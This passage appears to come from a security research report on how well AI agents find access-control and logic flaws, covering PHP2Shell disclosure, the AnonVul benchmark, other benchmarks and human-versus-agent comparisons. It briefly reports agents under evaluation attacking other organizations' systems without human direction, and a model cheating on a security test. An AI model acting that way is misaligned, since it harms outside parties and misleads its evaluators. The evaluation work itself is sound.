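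Rubrik received so many findings from Mythos Preview that it rebuilt its review process instead of adding human reviewers. It chose not to automate every part of the repair work, and for critical issues it prioritized automation it could trust over as much automation as possible. SC Media does not list the steps that Rubrik left to people. For an access flaw, the best steps to leave to people are deciding what the rule should be and approving changes to a shared check, because a mistake in either can affect every user without triggering an error.

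### When several teams find the same flaw

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws together called PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to take control of a web server without a password (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). The flaws were in PHP itself, not in any application's access rules, but they show what can happen when several teams examine the same code with similar tools.

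An outside audit had drawn attention to one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, recounts why PHP's security team didn't fix it then. The flaw was in code that nearly every request uses, and each possible fix risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to overload or forcing changes to many extensions. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

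On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. The new reports made the flaws' full impact clear, and fixing them became the top priority for the security staff of the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21 credits Calif with finding one of the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the security company Wiz independently found and reported both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) instead says that OpenAI and Wiz verified Calif's discovery. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same flaw within six weeks, which supports OpenAI's account.

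Finders commonly give maintainers 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. This works only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. An older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite is that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

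If ten other teams search the same code during those 90 days, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. Teams that use similar models will tend to miss the same flaws, but if one team found a flaw with a widely available model, that is a reason to think others can too.

The PHP Foundation had planned to release its fixes well within 90 days. Rumours began to spread on social media two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video revealing more details. The foundation moved the release forward by a day, to October 21. That morning Chainguard, which distributes secure software packages, published packages containing the fix before the official release. Attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

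It is less clear whether anyone had a working attack by then. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) says that several security companies saw attempts. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify publishing early, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. The PHP Foundation examined several of the attack programs that circulated the evening before the release and found that none worked.

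Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several parties, as people use AI to audit the same foundational code. Linux maintainers have responded by asking people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. This avoids relying on secrecy when others can easily find the same bug, but it also alerts attackers who hadn't found it. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan based on the PHP case. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, says the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first.

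A shorter deadline would reduce the risk of rediscovery but leave less time to test a fix. The time vendors take to fix flaws has barely changed so far. In a sample of flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system.

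Releasing a fix also gives attackers information they can use to write an attack before everyone has installed it. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote attacks on web browsers within hours. Public records don't yet show real attacks arriving sooner, but many systems stay unpatched for a long time. Greig reports an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix, partly because PHP no longer updates versions older than 8.2.

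Attackers may need even less time to understand the patch for an access flaw. Anyone who reads a change that adds a membership check to `export` can see what the old version allowed. The maintainers should therefore have packages and instructions ready for every supported version before they publish the change.

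## Measuring how many logic flaws agents find

Confirmation rates and fix counts cover only the flaws an agent reported. To estimate how many it misses, researchers give it software containing a flaw they already know about and record whether it finds the flaw. AnonVul, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most direct test of this kind for access rules and other business logic.

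### 132 real flaws with the names removed

Yang and colleagues started with open-source software flaws made public between January 2025 and March 2026, and kept those that broke a rule specific to the application, like Graylog's token flaw. They could faithfully rebuild 132 of 154 candidates, in nine programming languages. The others needed licensed software or lacked enough public evidence.

Each flaw has a sandbox with its own users, data and supporting services. The researchers removed product names, version numbers and advisory IDs. Graylog, for example, became "operations-console". They also changed combinations of web addresses, headers and port numbers that could identify a product. Roles, permissions and workflows stayed the same, so an agent could still work out the application's rules.

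The agent receives the application's address, a login with limited permissions, and instructions to look for a logic flaw. It doesn't know which flaw the researchers are testing. To succeed, it must break the rule in the running application, where a hidden oracle checks the effect. The agent has only the running application in one setting and can also read the source code in the other. Each system had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5.

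| System | Running application only | With source code | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Even the best system failed in more than three-quarters of its attempts. With 264 attempts per system, each overall rate has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, so the order of second, third and fourth place is uncertain.

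Source code helped every system, and GPT-5.4 most of all. Between them, the systems found 58 of the 132 flaws with source code and 41 without it. Across both settings they found 63, and no system found the other 69. The systems tended to find the same flaws, with 43 of the 63 found by at least two of them.

Authorization flaws were easier to find than average. The pooled success rate was 10.8 percentage points higher for flaws that involved binding an object or principal than for the rest. It was 11.9 points lower for flaws in workflows and callbacks. No system found any of the flaws that depended on interpreting what data meant in context. AnonVul's average therefore probably understates how well these agents find missing permission checks.

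In 72% of the failed attempts, the agent submitted no candidate flaw, leaving a person nothing to review. Kimi K2.6 submitted a candidate in only 6.4% of its attempts, but 88% of those submissions identified the right flaw. MiniMax M2.5 submitted one in 45.5% of its attempts, but only 10% of its submissions were right.

### Five kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues examined all 1,353 failed attempts and assigned each to one of five classes. The shares differ greatly between systems.

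| Why the attempt failed | All six systems | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't infer the rule | 34.6% | 59.1% | 20.8% | 28.1% |
| It lost control of the test | 24.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 55.8% |
| It pursued the wrong thing | 22.2% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 7.6% |
| It misjudged a result | 14.4% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| It didn't use evidence it had | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

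To infer the rule, an agent has to work out which users shouldn't be able to take which actions, on which objects, and when. The Gitea flaw let read-only collaborators access unpublished releases with a single ordinary request. Agents still missed it in 8 of 12 attempts because they didn't recognise that these users shouldn't have access.

An agent can find the right code and still fail to test it properly. In Spree, an online shop platform, one guest could read another guest's completed order. GLM 5.2 found the relevant code but spent 106 actions looking up order numbers it had made up. It never found or created a real order to test with.

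GPT-5.4 often investigated the wrong thing. For example, in Moodle, a platform for online courses, a coordinator restricted to one group could read another group's protected data. GPT-5.4 instead reported that anyone could read some installation files, and never tested access between groups.

MiniMax M2.5 misjudged a result in XWiki, a wiki platform. It wrote a test that reported a confirmed vulnerability even when the application's response looked like a failure.

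Agents working on Keycloak, which manages logins for other applications, found a feature for exchanging login tokens and separately noticed a disabled account. None tested whether the feature refused disabled accounts, and all 12 attempts failed.

Failure to infer the rule is probably the largest class because the rule isn't stated in any one response or line of code. It also makes up a larger share of failures for the two Claude models. Kimi K2.6 often lost control before the rule mattered, while Opus 4.8 ran its tests more competently and was left with the harder problem of inferring the rule. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, but the classes can overlap, since an agent may pursue the wrong thing because it hasn't worked out the rule.

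A team can help with this kind of failure by writing down its access policy, much as supplying the violated rule helped in Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs.

### What more time and money changed

Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that all six systems had missed and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They also added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of 160 planned attempts, 8 succeeded, 131 failed, and safeguards blocked 21.

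GPT-5.6 Sol had four of the eight successes, Opus 4.8 had three and GPT-5.4 had one. Together they covered only three of the ten flaws. Five of the successes finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so they didn't need the larger budget. A stronger model or a luckier attempt would explain them better.

Extra time often prolonged an unproductive search. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 on Grav, a website builder, testing ideas about password resets, sessions and two-factor authentication that were unrelated to the flaw. On n8n, it tried 10,000 possible IDs and still missed the authorization rule. But the ten flaws were unusually hard, and a larger budget might help more with flaws that an agent nearly finds in 20 minutes.

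### How well the score predicts a real review

AnonVul's scores may understate what an agent would contribute to a code review. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent finds the one flaw the researchers chose. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea that did not count toward its score, though Gitea's developers might have wanted to know about them.

The agent must also demonstrate the flaw. Kimi K2.6 found a function in n8n's source code that didn't check who was stopping a workflow, which a human reviewer would have reported. Yang and colleagues counted the attempt as a failure because the agent never tested the flaw. Few failures were exactly like this one, but some agents that lost control of a test, as with Spree, had also found the right code. A benchmark that accepted written reports would probably produce higher scores, though it would need another way to reject incorrect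 reports.

A single attempt is also an unreliable measure. Yang and colleagues repeated 20 attempts, ten of which had succeeded. Five of the successes became failures, and all ten failures remained failures. The researchers deliberately included the five reversals in this sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often success is luck. But the reversals do mean that a team that runs an agent several times could find more flaws than the published rates suggest.

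In other ways the test is easier than real work. Every application contains a flaw, the researchers have set up the accounts and data, and wrong submissions carry no penalty. In a large codebase, the agent would first have to find the right part to examine.

The main results also stop at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and include none of Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts in the test with larger budgets, so its ability to find these flaws is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company strengthened the model's safeguards because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Safeguards can greatly affect a score. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that this specialised model completed 95% of a set of security requests, compared with 1.5% for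 standard GPT-5.6.

Other tests suggest newer models would do better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware that contained no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. These tasks cover many kinds of flaw, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the models find flaws in access rules. Newer Claude models also found more of the 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's experiment, which is more direct evidence, though those bugs were in libraries.

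### Does the model remember the flaw?

Yang and colleagues reran 20 of the flaws with the real product names and versions restored. The pooled success rate nearly doubled, from 21.25% to 40.83%. For Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

This may be because the model recalls the flaw from a public advisory, or just because it is familiar with the product. In 24.2% of the attempts with names visible, the agent mentioned known or suspected vulnerabilities in the product. In one Copyparty attempt, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled the product's search interface, which is ordinary product knowledge. Such familiarity could also make the rule easier to infer. With the names restored, only 7 of 142 failures occurred because the agent didn't infer the rule.

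When an agent reviews a famous open-source application, the model's extensive knowledge of the product is a legitimate advantage, so the higher rate may be the better guide. The lower rate is more relevant for private software that the model has never encountered.

Names can also mislead agents. On Gitea, Kimi K2.6 recalled earlier flaws and spent the whole attempt looking for similar ones. Overall, 64 attempts changed from failure to success when the names were restored, and 17 from success to failure, though some of these changes were probably due to chance.

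Researchers disagree about how much memorization inflates scores elsewhere. *RustMizan* (2026) deliberately trained three small models on a benchmark's answers, then altered the code without changing the flaws. The alterations removed up to 71.2 points of the inflation in the models' scores for locating vulnerable lines. This is good evidence that memorization can produce a high score, but not that it usually does, because ordinary training rarely focuses on one benchmark.

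*Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found no measurable advantage on code they might have seen in training. Hu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in reasoning errors between flaws published before and after the models' training data ended. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), models that saw only the filenames of a benchmark's test cases correctly guessed which were vulnerable about half the time, no better than chance. An agent also filtered false alarms well in five projects whose flaws and fixes came 10 to 12 months after its training cutoff.

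These results don't necessarily conflict with AnonVul's. A model is unlikely to remember one kernel function among hundreds of thousands, and a filename like "BenchmarkTest00171" gives it little to recall. But the name of a web application leads directly to its documentation and past advisories.

Older benchmarks have problems besides memorization. Korda and Evron cite a study of commonly used vulnerability datasets in which 20% to 71% of the labels were wrong and 17% to 99% of the samples were duplicates. Wrong labels could make a detector lose points for correct answers.

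### Other benchmarks

Several better-known benchmarks leave the names in and measure different skills. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects critical flaws in web applications. *BountyBench* (2025) uses flaws that earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) uses flaws that Google's fuzzing service found. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses flaws that the security company AISLE found with its own AI system.

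| Benchmark | Flaws | What the agent receives | What it must do | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | A running application and a list of eight goals | Achieve any of the goals | 90%, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| BountyBench, detection task | 40 | Source code and a running system | Find and demonstrate a flaw | 5%, Claude Code, 2025 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Source code and a description of the flaw | Write an input that triggers it | About 20% at launch |
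| HoF-Bench | 95 | Source code, with the vulnerable files pointed out | Describe the flaw, its cause and its effect | 68%, GPT-5.6 luna, four runs, July 2026 |

*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that agents without a description of the flaw solved 8% to 10% of CVE-Bench tasks in March 2025, and that less than a year later GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90%. In its report on GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI described the model's score as slightly higher than earlier models' scores. With scores this close to the maximum, CVE-Bench can no longer distinguish between the best models.

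CVE-Bench's 90% and AnonVul's 23% are compatible. CVE-Bench lists goals such as logging in as the administrator or changing the database, and it's clear without knowing an application's policy that a stranger shouldn't do either. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench's applications relatively straightforward. Those flaws have been public since mid-2024, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks and used the original version of the benchmark, and later researchers found validity problems in that version's scoring.

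The BountyBench and CyberGym scores come from old models, and current ones very likely do much better. CyberGym mainly tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw already described to it, so it is a poor measure of whether an agent would notice a missing check. Still, models that score higher on it seem to find more unknown flaws. When Wang and colleagues had two models search 431 projects for such flaws, GPT-5 found 22 and the weaker GPT-4.1 found 7.

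HoF-Bench is more relevant to access control, because 37 of its 95 flaws involve authentication or authorization. Simecek and colleagues tested ten small, inexpensive models. On average, 8.1 of the ten found each access flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. They suggest that the trust boundary is usually visible in the given files in JavaScript and PHP, while in C the evidence is often outside those files.

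These scores are high partly because an AI system had already found every flaw in HoF-Bench, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that such systems miss. The models were also told which files to read. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE. A language model judged the answers without a human audit, but the team published its data so that others can check it.

Benchmark scores can help a team decide which agents to try. Lbath and colleagues treat these scores only as complementary evidence because they measure performance on prepared targets. A team has to test an agent on the team's own code to know how well it will do there.

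### Testing an agent on one's own code

A company's past flaws make a good test because its engineers know the rule each flaw broke, its cause and its fix. For each flaw, the team gives the agent the code as it was just before the fix and asks it to look for access flaws. *N-Day-Bench*, by the developer mufeedvh, uses the same method with public flaws and draws new cases every month so that models are less likely to have seen them.

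The agent must not be able to find the answer anywhere except in the code. Endor Labs, a security company, lists several places from which answers leak into coding tests, including the project's version history, patches on the internet, and a copy of the code in the test environment with the flaw already fixed. In one of its tests, the company removed 38 confirmed cases of cheating from Claude Opus 5's results, which lowered the model's security score.

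| Where the answer could leak | How to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Use private code, or flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff |
| Version history | Copy the files without the history |
| Internet | Block everything except the connection to the model |
| Installed packages | Check that none contains a fixed copy of the code |
| Comments and tickets | Remove any that discuss the flaw |
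| Instructions | Don't name the affected feature or the missing check |

If some flaws are older than the model's training cutoff, the team should score them separately. *JavaVulBench* (2026) does this and asks users to report the score for newer flaws alongside the overall one.

The team also needs to decide in advance what counts as finding a flaw. HoF-Bench's standard, which requires the agent to identify the right code, root cause, attack condition and effect, works well for written reports. For the document service's export links, "former members can still use their links" would count, but "the link codes are too short" would not. Building a live demonstration for every flaw takes longer. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours for each one in CVE-Bench, though a company that already has a test copy of its product should need less.

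The test should include code without the flaw, because an agent that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The fixed version of each case is the natural choice, as in RepoPairBench. *RealVuln* (2026) also includes 120 traps, which are safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. A route that is public by design would be a good trap for an access review. Someone who knows the product should check any other flaws the agent reports, since some may be real flaws that nobody had found.

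Each case needs several runs. In HoF-Bench, one run found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found more flaws than four runs of the best single model (70 compared with 65), at about half the cost ($66 compared with $128).

Small tests can't reliably distinguish between agents with similar recall. If an agent finds 12 of 20 past flaws, its measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A second agent that finds 14 may be no better. The team will learn more from reading the cases that only one agent found than from comparing the totals.

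A company with few past flaws can plant some by removing checks from a private copy of its code. The model can't have seen these before. They may be too easy to find, however, because the altered route stands out from neighbouring routes that still have the check. Removing the check from every similar route would make the test harder.

Past flaws are also a biased sample, because they include only those that someone found. Engineers may adjust their prompts until the agent finds all of them, and then the score no longer predicts much about how well it finds other flaws. A team should set some cases aside and never use them for tuning. When a customer or an outside researcher reports a new access flaw, the team can run the agent on the unfixed code before anyone adds the details to a prompt or publishes them.

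## Comparing agents with expert human reviewers

A company that tests an agent on past flaws in the company's own code learns how many the agent can find. To decide whether the agent could do a human reviewer's job, the company also needs to know how many a person would find in the same code. Recent evidence is much scarcer for people than for agents, and some claims that agents have reached "expert" level don't account for the flaws the agents missed.

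### What "expert" means

Lbath and colleagues rate agents on two scales. The autonomy scale runs from A0 to A5 and is modelled on the levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving a person still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | First shown for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | Not dated |
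| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole search, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the search of a given target without human help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

Lbath and colleagues don't lower a system's level when a person checks its results afterwards, because they use that check to measure correctness. The A4 date is slightly generous because it comes from XBOW, whose staff reviewed its reports before sending them. Without XBOW, the date would be August 2025. The A5 case was a security incident. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organizations' systems without human direction, and over days to weeks they found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

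The other scale, C0 to C3, measures correctness. At C1, most of a system's reports are real. At C2, which Lbath and colleagues call "expert", its reports are real as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert's rate. C3 applies the same standard to code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. Agents working at A4 reached C2 in August 2025 and C3 in May 2026.

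These ratings measure only precision. They leave out missed flaws, which nobody can count in real software. Suppose a codebase contains 100 flaws. An agent that submits 10 reports, 9 of them real, has a precision of 90% and meets the expert standard, but it misses 91 flaws. A person who submits 60 reports, 45 of them real, finds five times as many flaws but doesn't meet the standard, because their precision is 75%.

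A test of access-control flaws had a similar result. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares 17 configurations on flaws that let a user reach someone else's data by supplying its ID. Claude Mythos came fifth on precision, at 80.0%, but fifteenth on recall, at 13.9%. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws, the most of any configuration, and its precision was only 3.5 percentage points lower than Mythos's. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security harness, which may partly explain the low recall. Even so, the result shows that a model with high precision can still miss most flaws.

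### How well people review code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known flaws of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (an attacker gets a page to run code in another visitor's browser), and cross-site request forgery (an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended).

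None of the developers found all seven flaws. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. People therefore seem to face much the same trade-off between precision and recall as agents.

*Less is More*, by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, says earlier research found that developers often miss even well-known flaws that are easy to detect. Initial evidence suggests that reviewers' attitudes and habits are a major cause, so many may be able to find more than they do. A study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, found that its code reviews tended to miss problems such as buffer overflows. It also found early signs that reviews by more than two people were better at catching security issues.

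The participants in the 2013 experiment were developers, so the results don't measure what experts can do. Someone who audits login systems for a living might find much more. The three types of flaw were also generic, so the results are weak evidence of how well people find broken access rules.

For many companies, the right comparison may be ordinary developers rather than security experts. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) describes organizations moving security checks to earlier stages of development, including code review, so the alternative to an agent may be a busy colleague with no special security training.

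### Ten professionals and an agent called ARTEMIS

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents test the same university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. Penetration testers look for ways into a running system, with its owner's permission. The professionals worked for up to ten hours each. The agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that assigns work to other agents, and a separate component that checks findings before submission.

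The researchers scored each valid finding on its severity and on how much technical skill it took to find and exploit.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
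| Lowest-scoring human tester | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, so its rank didn't depend on the points for technical skill. But the professionals made fewer false reports, and eight of the ten submitted only valid findings.

One of ARTEMIS's mistakes was to report that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned a success code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately.

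The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the test cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost as little as $18 an hour, but that version used only GPT-5 and ranked seventh. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones would very likely do better.

The study was shorter than a real penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about it, and ten people are too few for reliable statistics. More importantly for code review, the participants attacked a live network, scanning for outdated servers, weak passwords and badly configured machines. Most of that work involves no source code, so ARTEMIS's second place is only weak evidence that an agent could outperform an expert at finding a missing permission check in a large codebase.

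### Where people still lead

Human reviewers have an advantage when the access rule is unwritten and known only to the people who built the product. In AnonVul, the benchmark of business-logic flaws, agents failed most often because they didn't infer the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly missed a flaw when it reviewed a design document for Category Labs, the blockchain developer, although it found another that may have been more subtle. Category Labs' network requires accounts to keep some money in reserve for fees. Like Graylog's token check, the reserve check in an early design examined the wrong party. It checked only the account that sent a transaction, but a transaction could also spend money from a second account if that account's owner had authorized a program to act for it.

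Claude also repeatedly missed a flaw in the code that enforced the reserve. Category Labs' own developers had introduced the flaw despite knowing the product well, because one group changed what it meant to read an account's balance and didn't explain the change well to the rest of the team. The flaw crashed a computer on the company's test network. Claude found it after Category Labs gave it a precise specification and asked for a counterexample.

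People who know the product have this advantage, whether or not they are security experts. An outside consultant, like an agent, has to infer the rules, but will usually ask someone when a rule seems unclear. An agent could do the same if it can send questions to the developers.

Human reviewers may also know more about how customers deploy the software. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of models' findings for the security company Palo Alto Networks were false. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. This is evidence that context matters and that an agent can acquire some of it. For the document service, a team could provide the production settings and a list of which other services can reach each route. Facts that nobody has recorded, such as a large customer's staff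 sharing a login, would be harder to provide.

Deciding which risks to accept differs from other review tasks because the code may not contain a correct answer. For the document service's long-lived export links, someone has to weigh the convenience against the danger and take responsibility for the choice. Models are poorly suited to this because they often overrate severity, but outside experts can't make the decision for a company either. Once the company writes down its decision, an agent can apply it to every later finding, perhaps more consistently than a group of reviewers would.

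There is less evidence that people are good at judging when a review is complete. In the ARTEMIS study, Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the human testers kept submitting findings throughout their time. ARTEMIS worked for much longer but sometimes left a machine too early. On one machine, it reported minor configuration problems but missed a flaw that gave complete control of the machine, which 80% of the professionals found. ARTEMIS found the flaw after the researchers gave it hints, so its main difficulty was noticing the flaw rather than exploiting it.

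But people also leave work unfinished. One professional noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, though others reported it. In the 2013 experiment, every developer stopped before finding all the flaws. Experts have probably learned to recognise some signs that a review is incomplete, such as an unexamined second way to log in, but they still can't know that they have found everything.

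### Where agents lead

An agent can read far more code than a person has time for. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read a million lines once. Agents can also divide the work. ARTEMIS had up to eight agents investigating different leads at once, so it could follow up a new discovery without abandoning the previous one.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, repeats one company's claim that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that the recent rise in discoveries may partly reflect higher spending. Anthropic's programme to secure important software included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and a company that spent a similar amount on human reviewers would presumably find more flaws too.

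Agents are also more persistent at tedious work. In the ARTEMIS study, 60% of the professionals found a flaw in a device for managing servers remotely. An older device on the network had the same flaw, but modern browsers wouldn't load its page because its encryption was out of date, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which didn't depend on a browser, got in. For similar reasons, a simple harness that made a model read every file easily found the phpIPAM flaw described earlier.

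Reviewers have limited time and may reasonably skip code that has worked for years, so old code could be where agents help most. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly number of reported serious flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times as high from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase came from a rise in reports of every kind. Few of the records name the tool that found the flaw, and outside the Linux kernel, researchers know the flaw's age for only 2% to 3% of records. These figures therefore can't establish how many of the old flaws agents found, although the timing fits the arrival of capable agents.

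Some old flaws may have survived because nobody examined the right code closely, rather than because they were hard to understand. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested, including a small, cheap one, detected a FreeBSD flaw when given the relevant code. Anthropic had presented that flaw as a major discovery. However, AISLE sells a competing system, and it removed much of the difficulty by choosing the code for the models. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, the model Qwen 3.6-plus missed the vulnerable function seven times and identified it once. Given only the function, it matched the best frontier models in six of eight attempts.

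### Three models, 121 findings

Echo, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, tested whether one good model is enough to find vulnerabilities by running three on the same code. Its announcement appears in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 searched three popular open-source projects with the same harness and initially reported 446 possible flaws. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws in code that attackers couldn't reach, 121 remained.

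Of those findings, 100 each came from a single model, 20 came from two models, and one came from all three. No model did best on every project. The search with Mythos cost about $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 found some confirmed flaws that the other two missed.

In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), an Echo researcher explains why only Mythos found a flaw that let bad input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was checking for another kind of attack. A second model can therefore help by reading different files or by checking the same files for different kinds of attack.

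Echo's figures probably exaggerate how much the models differ. Each model searched each project only once, and even the same model can find different flaws on a second attempt. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 known flaws. For most of the models, the three runs together found substantially more flaws than one run did. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 300 repeated scans of JavaScript code. Findings that matched the benchmark's known flaws were stable, but the models' additional reports varied heavily between runs. Some of Echo's 100 single-model findings may therefore reflect chance.

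Some of the models' findings may also be wrong. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Echo tested only the 55 findings that models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 at high severity. Smith reports that 11 others worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work. GLM-5.3, one of the models being compared, wrote the tests used to help judge the others. Echo also has an interest in concluding that one model is not enough, because it sells a service that runs several.

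*LLM Code Reviews* provides some independent support. Of its 154 confirmed code defects, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Adding a second model from a different provider raised the share found from 33.6% to 57.1%, and further models added less. This study didn't repeat identical runs either, but both results suggest that a team that can afford two searches should consider two different models.

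Agreement between models is also poor evidence that a finding matters. All three of Echo's models flagged the same eight of the original 446 possible flaws, and seven of those eight failed the filtering. GLM-5.3 rated another issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo's validation rated it low. A written list of the project's accepted behaviour might have resolved the disagreement.

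### Estimating what everyone missed

Category Labs describes an argument that applies capture-recapture, a method for estimating animal populations, to software flaws. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, biologists can catch some, mark them and release them, then later catch a second group and count how many have marks. If few do, the pond probably contains many frogs.

Suppose one search of the document service finds 40 real flaws, a second finds 30, and 10 appear in both. The second search found 10 of the first search's 40, or 25%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the code, its 30 flaws should be about 25% of the total:

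N ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 10 = 120

The two searches found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

This calculation assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first search found it. That is usually false for two agents, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

To see the effect, suppose the code really contains 240 flaws. The first search finds 40 ÷ 240 = 1/6 of them and the second finds 30 ÷ 240 = 1/8. If the searches were independent, they would share about

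240 × 1/6 × 1/8 = 5 flaws

Both searches tend to find the easy flaws, so they share 10 instead. The formula then gives 120, half the real number. More generally, the estimate is too low when two searches share more flaws than independent searches would.

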